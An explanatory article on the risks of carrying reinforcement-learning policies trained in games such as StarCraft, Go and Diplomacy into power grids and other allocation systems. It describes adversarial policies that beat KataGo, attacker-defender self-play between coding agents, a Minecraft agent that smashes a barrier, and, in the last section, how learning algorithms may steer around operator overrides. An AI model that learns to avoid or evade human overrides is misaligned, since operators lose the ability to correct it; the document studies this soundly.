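# Risks of carrying policies learned in adversarial games into real resource-allocation systems

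## What moves from a game to a real allocation system

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise its total score over time. The method became famous through games. Programs from the laboratory DeepMind beat South Korea's top Go player in 2016 and a professional player of the strategy video game StarCraft II in December 2018. Engineers have since proposed the same methods for power grids, delivery networks and markets, and have put them to use in some places.

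A StarCraft player gathers materials, decides what to build with them and sends units where they matter most, which is roughly what a logistics planner does. But a game also has an opponent and an agreed score, and it can be restarted. A program that has adapted to these conditions may do harm where real customers depend on its choices. The amount of harm depends on what engineers carry over from the game, which is often less than the word "transfer" suggests.

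### A dispatcher with too little power

Suppose a dispatcher has 10 megawatts to share among three districts on a winter evening. Districts A and B each ask for 4 megawatts and district C asks for 7, so supply falls 5 short of demand. The dispatcher's *policy* is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that maps what the system observes (demand, supply, the state of the lines) to what it does (the split). The *reward* is the number that training maximises, and the choice of reward settles who goes short:

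- If the reward counts fully supplied districts, the best split gives A and B their 4 megawatts each. The remaining 2 cannot fill C's request, so the policy earns the same whether it sends them to C or wastes them.
- If the reward counts megawatts delivered, every split that uses all 10 scores the same, including one that gives C its 7, A the other 3 and B nothing.
- If the reward penalises the largest percentage shortfall, each district gets two-thirds of what it asked for.

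A policy π collects rewards r₁, …, r_T over an evening of T decisions, and training searches for the π with the highest average total, E[r₁ + … + r_T]. The average covers only the evenings that occur in training, so a kind of evening that never occurs there has no influence on the result.

Those evenings usually come from a *simulator*, a program that computes what would follow from each action, because running an untrained policy on a live grid is too risky. Engineers call the difference between a policy's performance in its simulator and on the real system the *sim-to-real gap*.

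A second program can act as the dispatcher's opponent by choosing which power line to cut. If its reward is the dispatcher's with the sign reversed, the two are playing a *zero-sum game*, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A *minimax policy* does as well as possible against the worst opponent. A dispatcher following one holds power in reserve against the most damaging cut, and pays for that reserve even on evenings when nothing breaks. *Adversarial training* means training a policy while a second program tries to make it fail. In *self-play*, the other player is a copy or an earlier version of the policy itself.

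Most real allocation is a *general-sum game*, in which players can gain or lose together. Suppose a neighbouring dispatcher has 3 megawatts to spare in the morning and ours has 3 to spare in the evening. A swap leaves each 3 better off. If training scores our dispatcher by its lead over the neighbour, which makes the game zero-sum, the swap scores 3 − 3 = 0, so training doesn't encourage it. Training does reinforce an action that loses our dispatcher 1 megawatt and the neighbour 3, because it raises the lead by 2, even though both grids end up with less.

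### Algorithm, training set-up, trained policy

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, shows which parts of a game-playing system can be separated from the game. DeepMind first trained neural networks to imitate strong human players, using game records from Blizzard, the game's publisher. Fortune reported in October 2019 that imitation alone was enough to beat about 85% of players. Copies of the program then played one another, and DeepMind added "exploiters", versions trained to find the main program's weak points rather than to win in general. David Silver, who led DeepMind's reinforcement learning research, compared them to a boxer's sparring partners. After 44 days, the equivalent of some 200 years of human play, AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of human players.

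The *algorithm* is the procedure that updates the network based on wins and losses. The *training set-up* consists of the human records, the self-play, the exploiters, and the reward for winning. The *trained policy* is the finished network, which ran on an ordinary gaming laptop. Even within StarCraft, DeepMind needed a separate policy for each of the game's three races, because each race calls for different tactics.

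Reusing the algorithm is the most common kind of transfer and the least dramatic. In a well-known early case, described in Science News' *AI can learn real-world skills from playing StarCraft and Minecraft*, OpenAI trained a team of five programs to play the battle game Dota 2, then used the same algorithms to teach a robot hand to manipulate objects. The hand had its own network, a new simulator and a new task. An engineer who did this for the dispatcher would likewise start from an untrained network. Any bad behaviour would come from the new reward or simulator and have little to do with the algorithm's history in games.

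Reusing the training set-up brings more of the game into the real system. In 2019 Fortune reported that the self-driving car company Waymo used self-play but that businesses had rarely adopted it. Some set-ups transfer well. Jakob Foerster, then at Facebook AI Research, and colleagues used StarCraft to prepare machines that cannot count on a steady link to a central controller, such as trucks spread over a long highway. Their training scheme does not depend on combat. During training, a central program monitors the whole team and, after each trial, compares what happened with what would have happened if one member had acted differently while the rest did the same. If a fleet answers 9 calls with a certain van in the north, and would have answered 7 had the van stayed at the depot, the van gets credit for 2. Once training ends, the central program is removed and each unit acts on what it can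 detect nearby.

Other set-ups use rewards that depend on combat. Science News also describes a StarCraft team from Yizhou Wang of Peking University and colleagues, in which a "coach" program gives general instructions to semi-independent units. Teams of at least ten units won 60 to 82% of their battles, depending on the challenge. Each unit earned rewards when enemies were eliminated nearby and when the team won. A delivery company could keep the coach but would need a new reward, because nothing in a delivery round corresponds to eliminating an enemy.

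Developers rarely move a whole trained policy from a game to a real system, and the most obvious reason is that it seldom works. Sebastian Risi of the IT University of Copenhagen told Science News that a Go program trained on the standard 19-by-19 board would probably need complete retraining to play on an 18-by-18 one, and that changing StarCraft's units would have the same effect. A power grid differs from StarCraft much more than those two Go boards differ from each other.

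A general agent, which learns reusable skills in games and applies them to new tasks, is the exception to watch. Caiming Xiong of the software company Salesforce and colleagues built an early version in the block-building game Minecraft that could reuse old skills on new problems. After training in a room with a single block, it picked the right block out of several 94% of the time, compared with 29% for a program without that ability. The skills carried over, at least between rooms in the same game.

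Bad habits can also carry over from a game to a real system. Priyam Parashar, a roboticist at the University of California, San Diego, and colleagues trained a Minecraft program to fetch a gold block from a second room, and another player then closed the doorway with glass. The program worked out how to shatter the glass, which was a correct solution within the game. Minecraft did not penalize breaking the glass, so the program had no occasion to learn that breaking things can do harm. Parashar conceded that a household robot should not treat a baby gate the same way, and suggested adding constraints, such as a rule against breaking things that belong to someone. But a programmer has to think of each constraint first.

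### What DeepMind proposed, and what reporters added

DeepMind spoke about StarCraft in broad terms, and journalists made most of the specific comparisons to resource allocation. When Blizzard announced in November 2016 that it would open StarCraft II to AI researchers, DeepMind called the game "a useful bridge to the messiness of the real world". Morris (2016) drew the comparison with planning logistics networks in *Google and Blizzard Will Help Researchers Use Starcraft to Train Artificial Intelligence*.

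In its January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind presented games as a way to test abilities that "scientific and real-world problems" require. That October, Oriol Vinyals, one of the researchers, said that many real problems involve complex predictions over very long sequences of data. Fortune suggested, in its own words, that AlphaStar's techniques might help with factory management, drug research and weather forecasting. DeepMind gave the BBC the examples of robots, self-driving cars and virtual assistants, which all act on incomplete information but are not allocation systems. Citing AlphaStar as a plan for running factories or supply chains therefore attributes to DeepMind more than it proposed.

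Sceptics doubted that even the techniques behind game-playing programs would transfer easily. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Quanta Magazine (2018), "I'm not sure the ideas in AlphaZero generalize readily". AlphaZero was DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, and researchers later adapted its method to power grids. The best-known objection came from Gary Marcus, a co-founder of the company Robust.AI, in the BBC's *DeepMind AI achieves Grandmaster status at Starcraft 2*. Marcus allowed that the techniques might prove commercially valuable, but said that they need huge quantities of data from settings that, like games, are "very stable". He added that the field had so far struggled to take them out of the laboratory, and that he did not see AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, as progress in that direction.

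This has aged unevenly as a forecast, because reinforcement learning now runs some real equipment, but it holds up better as a description of what the method needs. Data and stability are separate requirements, and a simulator supplies only the data. It can generate 200 years of experience in 44 days, but all of that experience follows the rules somebody wrote into it. AlphaStar could play badly even when the rules stayed the same. Raza Sekha, one of Britain's top StarCraft players, recalled a match in which the opponent built an odd army of only air units, and AlphaStar failed to adapt and lost.

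### The talks with National Grid

DeepMind's most direct move toward a real allocation system had little to do with games. In March 2017 it confirmed early talks with National Grid, which then balanced electricity supply and demand in Britain. Environment+Energy Leader's *DeepMind and National Grid in Talks to Use AI to Predict* (2017) reports that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, hoped to save 10% of the country's energy use through optimisation alone, without new infrastructure. National Grid was more guarded, telling City A.M. that it was in "the very early stages" of exploring what DeepMind could offer (*Google’s DeepMind is in talks with National Grid to apply artificial intelligence*).

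The technology that DeepMind discussed with the National Grid came from the company's work on cooling Google's data centres. In its statement in ITPro's *DeepMind discusses AI with the National Grid*, the company referred to "predictive machine learning". The talks do not seem to have led to an agreement, and the reason is unclear.

The work that followed was forecasting. *Machine learning can boost the value of wind energy* (Witherspoon and Fadrhonc, 2019) describes how DeepMind and Google applied machine learning to 700 megawatts of wind power because wind is hard to predict. Britain's grid operator, National Grid ESO, began working on solar forecasting with Open Climate Fix, a non-profit that a former DeepMind researcher co-founded. Open Climate Fix's *AI-Based Weather Forecasting is Enabling the Renewable Energy Transition* reports two joint projects with Google DeepMind, in Britain and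 India, to bring AI weather forecasts to grid operators.

A policy carries different risks from a forecast. When a solar forecast is wrong, a person in the control room still decides which power station to use. A policy makes that decision itself, so its mistakes affect customers unless someone intervenes.

### Wargames, and the plans of 2025 and 2026

Military planners saw a use for game-playing programs early. After DeepMind's Go victory in 2016, the Chinese military published a document on the "enormous potential" of AI in combat command. DeepMind has pledged never to develop technology for lethal autonomous weapons, and Silver said AlphaStar had no more military use than a chess program.

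Researchers elsewhere took up the approach anyway. Some connected reinforcement learning to Command: Modern Operations, a commercial simulator that several armed forces use, and rewarded the program both for reaching broad objectives and for exploring. Others turned StarCraft II into a military scenario and used it to compare a language model that drafts battle plans against a human expert and reinforcement learning programs. The language model produced first drafts within seconds. These projects carried over the training set-up or used the game as a test bench, but neither put AlphaStar's trained networks in control of anything.

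The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes the centre's first AI-enabled wargame, held on 28 November 2025. The exercise put people and AI together to examine whether human–AI teams are workable in the centre's training and planning.

DeepMind's ambitions for energy have grown since 2017. In an interview that Versolexis had online in April 2026, Hassabis estimated that national grids could probably become 30 to 40% more efficient, three or four times the saving he had hoped for nine years earlier (though efficiency and energy use are not quite the same measure). The tools on offer have also changed. Fortune (2025) reported that, under a partnership with the British government, scientists will get priority access to systems for DNA sequencing, algorithm design, weather forecasting and research assistance. None of these is a game-playing policy, though AlphaEvolve,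 the algorithm designer, could affect allocation indirectly if someone used it to write scheduling software. In a consultation on AI in the energy system, the UK government considers planning, optimisation and coordination as well as forecasting, and says that deployment will bring risks that need managing. An engineer might use a learned policy for optimisation or coordination.

### How the two settings differ

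The table compares a competitive game with a typical allocation system. An *operator* is a person responsible for the real system who can overrule the policy. In an *override*, the operator replaces the action the policy chose.

| | Competitive game, such as StarCraft II | Allocation system, such as a grid or vehicle fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | A player who is trying to win | Mostly weather, breakdowns and changing demand; sometimes a rival or an attacker |
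| Rules | Fixed during play and written in code | Equipment ages, prices move, laws change, customers adapt |
| Resets | Every match starts afresh | None; an empty battery or a burnt-out transformer carries over into the next hour |
| Score | Victory, which both sides accept as the aim | A stand-in for several aims, such as cost, reliability and fairness |
| Who bears losses | The player, and units that exist only in the game | Customers, patients and workers, who seldom had a say |
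| Who may intervene | Nobody during a match | Operators, by override; regulators, by changing what the policy may do |

Resets matter because reinforcement learning depends on trying things that fail. Silver told the BBC that to find a new StarCraft strategy unaided, a program has to stumble on a long series of unlikely steps, each of which "looks really bad from where you are". In a simulator those steps use only computing time, but on a live grid each would be an actual bad decision that affects people. Engineers therefore do the exploring in simulation, and the simulator's errors carry over to the real system.

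The last row has no counterpart in training. AlphaStar played for the equivalent of two centuries without anyone overriding its moves. Parashar suggested making programs trained in simulated worlds ask people for help when they need it. Engineers would have to add that behaviour, since there is nobody to ask in a StarCraft match.

The opponent is the one difference between the game and the real system that can help a policy. A dispatcher trained against a program that cuts the most damaging power line has trained on outages that storms may never cause, and the mathematics of zero-sum games can sometimes guarantee it a minimum level of performance. That guarantee covers only the game as the engineers defined it, including the opponent's possible moves and the reward.

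## What winning at a game guarantees, in theory and in tests with new players

The guarantee comes from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. The theorem covers two-player games with a finite list of options for each player and payoffs that add up to zero. Most allocation systems don't meet these conditions. Even in games that do, a policy can win almost every match and still be far from the safe policy that the theorem describes.

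### The minimax theorem

Suppose an attacker can cut either the northern or the southern power line into a city, and the dispatcher can back up only one of them with its reserve. The attacker and dispatcher choose at the same time. The table gives the megawatts that still reach customers.

| | Attacker cuts north | Attacker cuts south |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve in the north | 10 | 4 |
| Reserve in the south | 6 | 10 |

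A dispatcher that always backs the southern line is guaranteed 6 megawatts, and one that always backs the northern line only 4. Choosing at random guarantees a higher average. If the dispatcher backs the north with probability 0.4, a northern cut leaves customers with 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6 megawatts on average, and a southern cut leaves 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 7.6. The attacker cannot push the average lower, but it can stop the dispatcher from doing any better by cutting the north with probability 0.6.

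Von Neumann proved that every such game has a number like 7.6, its *value* v. Let x and y be the probabilities with which the dispatcher and the attacker choose their options, and let u(x, y) be the dispatcher's average payoff. Then

max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y) = v

The left side is the most the dispatcher can guarantee if the attacker knows the dispatcher's probabilities. The middle is the lowest average the attacker can hold the dispatcher to.

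A pair of policies is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. Suppose the dispatcher plays its equilibrium policy and the attacker departs from its own. The attacker cannot gain from the change, and because its gains are exactly the dispatcher's losses, the dispatcher cannot lose from it. An equilibrium policy therefore secures at least v against any opponent, whether an expert, a beginner or an unfamiliar program. This holds for whichever equilibrium training finds, because the dispatcher's policy from one equilibrium paired with the attacker's policy from another still yields v.

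The guaranteed 7.6 megawatts is an average, so some evenings will bring only 4. The guarantee also requires that the attacker not see the random draw. If the attacker finds out where the reserve is before it cuts, the average falls to 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.2 megawatts. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker that can cut both lines, because that is a different game.

In principle, self-play can find an equilibrium policy. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) used a procedure in which each player keeps a running total for each action of how much better it would have done than the player's actual choices, then favours the actions with the highest positive totals. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of the resulting policies comes within ε of an equilibrium, where ε is the policy's *exploitability*, the most that anyone could gain by switching to a different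 policy. The number of rounds needed grows at worst like 1/ε², so halving ε can take four times as many rounds. For their full training method, the researchers proved convergence only for an exact version without neural networks, and only in two-player zero-sum games.

### Partners and third parties

One step in the safety argument assumes that whatever hurts the opponent helps the dispatcher, which depends on the payoffs being zero-sum. When two players can gain together, a mistake by one can hurt both.

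Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) illustrate the difference between competitive and cooperative games with two small examples in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive game, the program takes the branch that guarantees it at least 3 points. Its human opponent then errs, and the program gets 7. In the cooperative game, both players receive the same score. The program takes the branch that leads to 8 points if the human replies correctly, but the human errs and both get 1, the lowest score in the game.

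Cooperative games can also have more than one equilibrium. Suppose two neighbouring dispatchers can swap power over either of two lines. The swap is worth 3 megawatts to each if both open the same line, and nothing if they open different ones, so either matching choice is an equilibrium. A dispatcher trained by self-play will settle on one line more or less by accident, then score 3 every time in its simulator. If the neighbour's policy comes from a separate training run that settled on the other line, both score 0, and testing each policy against its own copy would not reveal the problem.

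Adding a third player creates a similar problem even when the payoffs add up to zero, because two players can then gain together at the third's expense. An opponent's mistake is also no longer guaranteed to help a player, since the other opponent may get the whole benefit.

### Overcooked with human partners

Carroll and colleagues measured how a trained policy performs with a partner it did not train with. They built a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, dish it up and deliver it, and each delivery earns the pair 20 points. The cooks don't compete, but they can block each other's way, and in one of the five kitchens neither can finish a soup alone. These tests change the policy's partner but keep the policy and the game the same.

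The researchers compared three kinds of policy. The first came from ordinary self-play. The second came from a population of three programs that trained with one another, with altered copies of the best regularly replacing the worst. The third trained with a program that imitated people. To build this program, the team recorded 12 to 17 games between humans in each kitchen and used part of the recordings.

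The self-play policies did very well when paired with copies of themselves. When paired with a simulated human built from the other part of the recordings, they struggled to match even a program that imitated people. The team then recruited 60 people online, paired each with one kind of policy, and had them play in all five kitchens. The policy trained with the human model scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Overall, it beat self-play (p = 0.01) and the population method (p < 0.01).

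The result with real people is weaker than the one in simulation. The researchers left out 41 games, mainly because the person seemed to be probing the program instead of cooking. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play policy used only the top one and waited there while its partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it travelled in only one direction and collided with people until they gave way. People learned to work around these habits, which probably explains why the scores fell less with humans than with the simulated partner. In a warehouse, staff would have to do extra work to accommodate the policy, and its score would not reflect that work.

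The human model may have helped only because it exposed the policy to a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, since the population method was supposed to provide variety and failed too. But that method used three programs with the same design, which are not very varied, and later work gives the idea more support. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, a program trained on deliberately different conventions. In a study with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, CoMeDi was the only one of four programs to beat the average score that people reached with an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

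Training partners have to vary in what they want as well as in how they work. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who wanted to make tomato soup alongside a program trained with a varied pool of partners. The program ignored the tomatoes and added onions, so the pair produced mixed soups that earned nothing. Its training partners had used different methods, but all had aimed to score as efficiently as possible.

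### Diplomacy and private conventions

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Bakhtin and colleagues used the version in which players cannot talk to each other. All players write their orders at the same time, and a unit's move often succeeds only if a neighbouring unit supports that exact move. Two players who want to attack a third must therefore coordinate who moves and who supports without discussing it.

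The team trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play, without records of human games. They compared it with SearchBot, an earlier program that learned from human games, and with a program that began from human play and improved by self-play. In each test, one copy of a program joined six copies of another. If the two programs were equally good, the single copy would average 14.3%.

| One copy of | With six copies of | Average score |
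|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Program that began from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Program that began from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

The two DORA runs are the clearest evidence that self-play produces conventions other players don't share. They used the same algorithm, reward and rules and differed only in their random starting point, yet each did badly among copies of the other. A lack of skill would not explain that. The last two rows show that a strong program can dominate one group of players and fail in another.

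Later work addressed this problem by tying self-play to human habits. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), training starts from a model that imitates human players and penalises departures from that model throughout. The strength of the penalty varies at random, and a weaker penalty leaves more room to optimise moves away from human play. An engineer could do something similar with a grid's dispatch records, but the resulting policy would inherit some of the dispatchers' mistakes.

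Bakhtin and colleagues also trained DORA on a two-player version, France against Austria, where the minimax theorem does apply. It averaged 78% against top human players over 26 games, after a statistical correction for luck. The team then froze that policy and trained a new program solely to beat it. The new program won 90.5% of the time, which showed that DORA was still far from unexploitable.

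### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so some policy must guarantee at least the game's value against any opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested how close KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, came to such a policy. They trained an attacker by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network for its likely moves but could not see the network's weights.

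The attacker was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 97% of games against a version that examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on good home hardware. The attacker loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture.

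A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and, playing without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and its average performance had been excellent for years, but as far as the researchers knew, no one had found the weakness.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker soon won 0 of 50 games against the updated program. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games.

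Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried harder to fix this weakness. They tested later versions of KataGo that had trained on more of these positions. They ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns improving. They also built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's design caused the weakness. The table shows how attackers that trained against each defence performed. A larger search makes the defended program stronger.

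| Defence | Attacker's win rate | Positions searched per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions, network of May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| Practice on attack positions, network of December 2023 | 91% | 512 |
| Practice on attack positions, network of May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, newly trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
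| Different neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

Each defence trained on an attack worked well against that attack. After nine rounds the defender beat the earlier attackers almost every time, but a new attacker overcame it with less than 5% of the computing power the defender had used. Most of the new attacks still captured a ring of stones, and a person would barely notice the differences in its shape. The 91% attack instead tricked KataGo into giving away two stones for no reason.

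The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096. In the nine-round training, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might yet protect a Go program fully. Methods that find weak spots with less computing would help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one, MADRID, which searches, without training an attacker, for situations in which a policy plays badly.

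The old network design cannot be the whole explanation, because the new network failed too. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never reach the unusual positions that would expose a mistake, so both copies keep making it. A dispatcher trained against a single simulated rival could likewise share a mistake with that rival.

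*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes a similar contest outside board games. Over eight rounds, AI coding agents wrote code to attack and defend a simulated self-driving system and a simulated walking humanoid. Some defences adapted successfully, but some attacks kept getting through, and in rounds five and six the attackers began to target the new defence itself. Each robot was tested in only one run, which is too few to estimate how often either outcome would occur.

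### The price of preparing for the worst

The nine-round training was an instance of a general method. Adversarial training looks for the policy that does best against the most damaging adversary:

max_π min_{a ∈ A} J(π, a)

Here J(π, a) is the average total reward of policy π when the adversary behaves according to a, and A contains every behavior allowed to the adversary. Engineers usually alternate between holding the policy fixed while the adversary learns to lower J and holding the adversary fixed while the policy learns to raise it. The adversary is also a trained program and may miss a weakness in the policy, so its failure to find one is only weak evidence that none exists.

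Preparing for the worst has a price even when the search works perfectly. Suppose an operator must choose between two plans for the evening. Plan A keeps a large reserve and always costs 6. Plan B keeps almost none, and costs 2 on a normal evening and 20 in the worst case. Minimax compares the worst outcomes, 6 and 20, and picks plan A. If the worst case has probability p, plan B costs on average

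2(1 − p) + 20p = 2 + 18p

which is less than 6 whenever p is below 4/18, or 2/9. If the worst case comes on one evening in twenty, plan B averages 2.9. The operator who follows minimax then pays 3.1 more per evening than necessary, and more than double the cost of plan B over a year.

An operator who thinks 20 understates the harm of a blackout has reason to correct that number. If the worst case should be 50, plan B averages 2 + 48p, and plan A is better once p exceeds 1/12. A harder problem is that nobody may know p, especially for events that have rarely happened.

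Engineers can respond by limiting the adversary instead of removing it. Suppose the records are not enough to determine p but make any value above 20% implausible. An adversary that can choose any p up to 20% can raise plan B's average cost to at most 5.6, so even a cautious operator would pick plan B. If the limit is 30%, the average cost can reach 7.4, and a cautious operator would pick plan A again. The choice of plan therefore depends heavily on what engineers allow the adversary to do, such as whether it may cut one line or three at once.

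The calculation changes when the opponent is real, because p then depends on the policy. An attacker who notices that the operator relies on plan B will try to cause the worst case as often as possible. If the attacker succeeds on one evening in four, plan B's average cost rises to 6.5, which is more than plan A's. Years of quiet evenings are a poor guide to p if nobody was attacking during them. The case for adversarial training is strongest in settings like this, such as fraud, sabotage and patrols that poachers can watch. It is weaker for power grids, which are usually disrupted by weather rather than by an attacker.

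Training against an attacker can bring large gains where attackers exist. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), training a language model against an attacker model cut the success rate of one standard attack method from 45.0% to 7.2%. Go is also a favourable case because the opponent is always trying to win, so, as Tseng and colleagues point out, there is no basic trade-off between ordinary and robust play. A delivery fleet, by contrast, may have to give up some efficiency on every ordinary day to prepare for a malicious opponent.

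### Language models that train on zero-sum games

Since at least 2024, researchers have also used self-play on competitive games to improve language models. They then use the trained network itself on new tasks, so this work is more relevant to wholesale transfer than most earlier results.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, a three-card form of poker and a simple negotiation game. The average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although its training included no such problems. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 expert games raised its score only to 39.7%. Models with more prior training gained only 1 to 2 points, so part of the improvement may have come from bringing out abilities that the raw model already had.

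Some reasoning habits transferred from games to mathematics better than others. The researchers used another language model to label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Working through cases one by one appeared in 72% of the games late in training and 71% of the solutions. Calculating expected values appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, perhaps because fewer problems call for it.

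The choice of opponent also mattered. Against a fixed opponent, the model's win rate climbed from 0% to 62.5% while its reasoning scores levelled off, a sign that it was learning the opponent's weaknesses. The effect was more extreme in *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), where a model that learned poker against a fixed expert scored zero in all five other games tested, including a slightly larger form of poker. A company that trains a bidding policy against one simulated competitor should expect it to transfer poorly too.

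Liu and colleagues left cooperative games to future work. Yuan and colleagues ran a partial test by placing a SPIRAL-trained model in a system where several copies solve problems together. It averaged 80.05%, against 79.14% for the same model without game training, so competition had done no visible harm. A model trained only on poker scored 81.54%, the same as one trained only on Hanabi, a card game in which the players share a score. Training on both kinds of game did best, at 82.15%. Practice at tic-tac-toe also improved play in a small version of Hanabi.

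These tests measure teamwork between copies that share the goal of finding the right answer. No copy could gain by not cooperating, as a rival delivery company or the operator of a neighbouring grid sometimes can.

In one of the three games in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025), two players divide ten coins each round. One player values each coin at 10 points and the other at 1. The roles vary, and a round of rock-paper-scissors determines who has the higher value. Each player sees only its own hand, so the two have to exchange messages to find out. If both demand all the coins, each gets five, and the pair earns 50 + 5 = 55 points, an average of 27.5 per player. If the coins go to whoever values them more, the pair earns 100, an average of 50 per player.

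Ordinary self-play, with each player rewarded for its own points, ended at 27.5. The models told each other the truth about their hands but then demanded everything. The same thing happened in the other two games and across several families of models. None of these games was zero-sum, so a history of competitive games cannot be the cause. Training each player to maximise its own reward was enough to produce this behaviour.

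Rewarding both players for their combined score raised the average to 49.9, but made them easy to exploit. When paired with greedy players, these cooperators scored 17.5 each while the greedy players scored 50.6. Piche and colleagues had more success with a method that reinforces actions that help the partner when recent rounds have gone well, and actions that hurt the partner when they have gone badly. Models trained this way averaged 41.6 with each other and lost only narrowly to greedy players, 26.2 to 30.0. The method isn't dependable yet, since two of eight training runs produced greedy models and all three attempts with a different family of models failed.

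Self-play can also lead to cooperation with people. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) trained language models on cooperative, competitive and mixed versions of one negotiation game. With human partners, the trained models scored 2.5 to 6 times as high as the untrained ones. The results may differ from DORA's because a language model has already learned many human conventions before it plays its first game.

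Widely used models differ greatly in their willingness to cooperate, for reasons that go well beyond games. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 standard games. The models competed in similar ways, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and shifted unpredictably between versions. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found that recent models consistently act selfishly in one-off dilemmas. Binding contracts and neutral mediators restored cooperation most effectively. Repeated dealings helped much less when partners kept changing, as they often do in freight or electricity markets.

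## How a learning system treats the people who override it

Game-playing policies train without overrides, but in service an operator can override them. A policy can learn to avoid overrides only if they occur during training or if it keeps learning in service. Whether it does depends on its learning algorithm, particularly on which action the algorithm credits for the result.

### Chosen and executed actions

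Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the system executes whatever action the policy chooses. Langlois and Everitt (2021) dropped that assumption in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* has the usual states, actions, rewards, and probabilities for how each action changes the state. It adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the system executes action a in state s when the policy is π. Without overrides, this equals π(a | s), the probability that the policy chooses a in state s. The function can describe how an operator, a safety filter or a worn-out motor changes the system's actions.

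Suppose action X is worth 10, but half the time the operator replaces it with action Z, which is worth 2. Action Y is worth 7, and the operator never replaces it. The averages are

choosing X: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6
choosing Y: 7

A method that compares policies by their total reward picks Y. If the operator replaces X with probability p, X earns an average reward of 10 − 8p, so Y earns more whenever p exceeds 3/8.

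Q-learning, a standard algorithm, picks X. It estimates the value of each action in each state and updates only the estimate for the action that the system executed. When the operator replaces X with Z, the reward of 2 counts towards Z, so the estimate for X reflects only the evenings when X goes ahead and earns 10. The estimates settle at 10 for X, 7 for Y and 2 for Z. The policy keeps choosing X however often the operator objects, and averages 6 an evening when it could earn 7 by choosing Y.

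This result depends on which action the software credits. If it credits the action the policy *chose*, the 2s count towards X, X's estimate falls to 6, and the same algorithm picks Y. An engineer could determine the result by accident when deciding which column of a log to train on.

### Results by learning objective

Most decisions also affect what happens later. After executing action a in state s, Q-learning moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards

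r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. The maximum assumes that the best next action will go ahead. Langlois and Everitt proved that the solution is the same as it would be if nobody ever overrode the policy.

Sarsa, a related algorithm, replaces the maximum with the value of a single next action. *Virtual Sarsa* draws that action from the policy, and overrides also end up having no effect on its estimates. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action the system actually executes next, so later overrides do affect its estimates.

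Suppose the dispatcher must first send its reserve either north, where it will then choose X, or south, where it will then choose Y. Without discounting, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa value north at 10 and south at 7, so they send the reserve north. Empirical Sarsa values north at only 6, so it sends the reserve south. But if X and Y are both available in a single decision, empirical Sarsa picks X, because the value it gives an action doesn't account for an override of that action.

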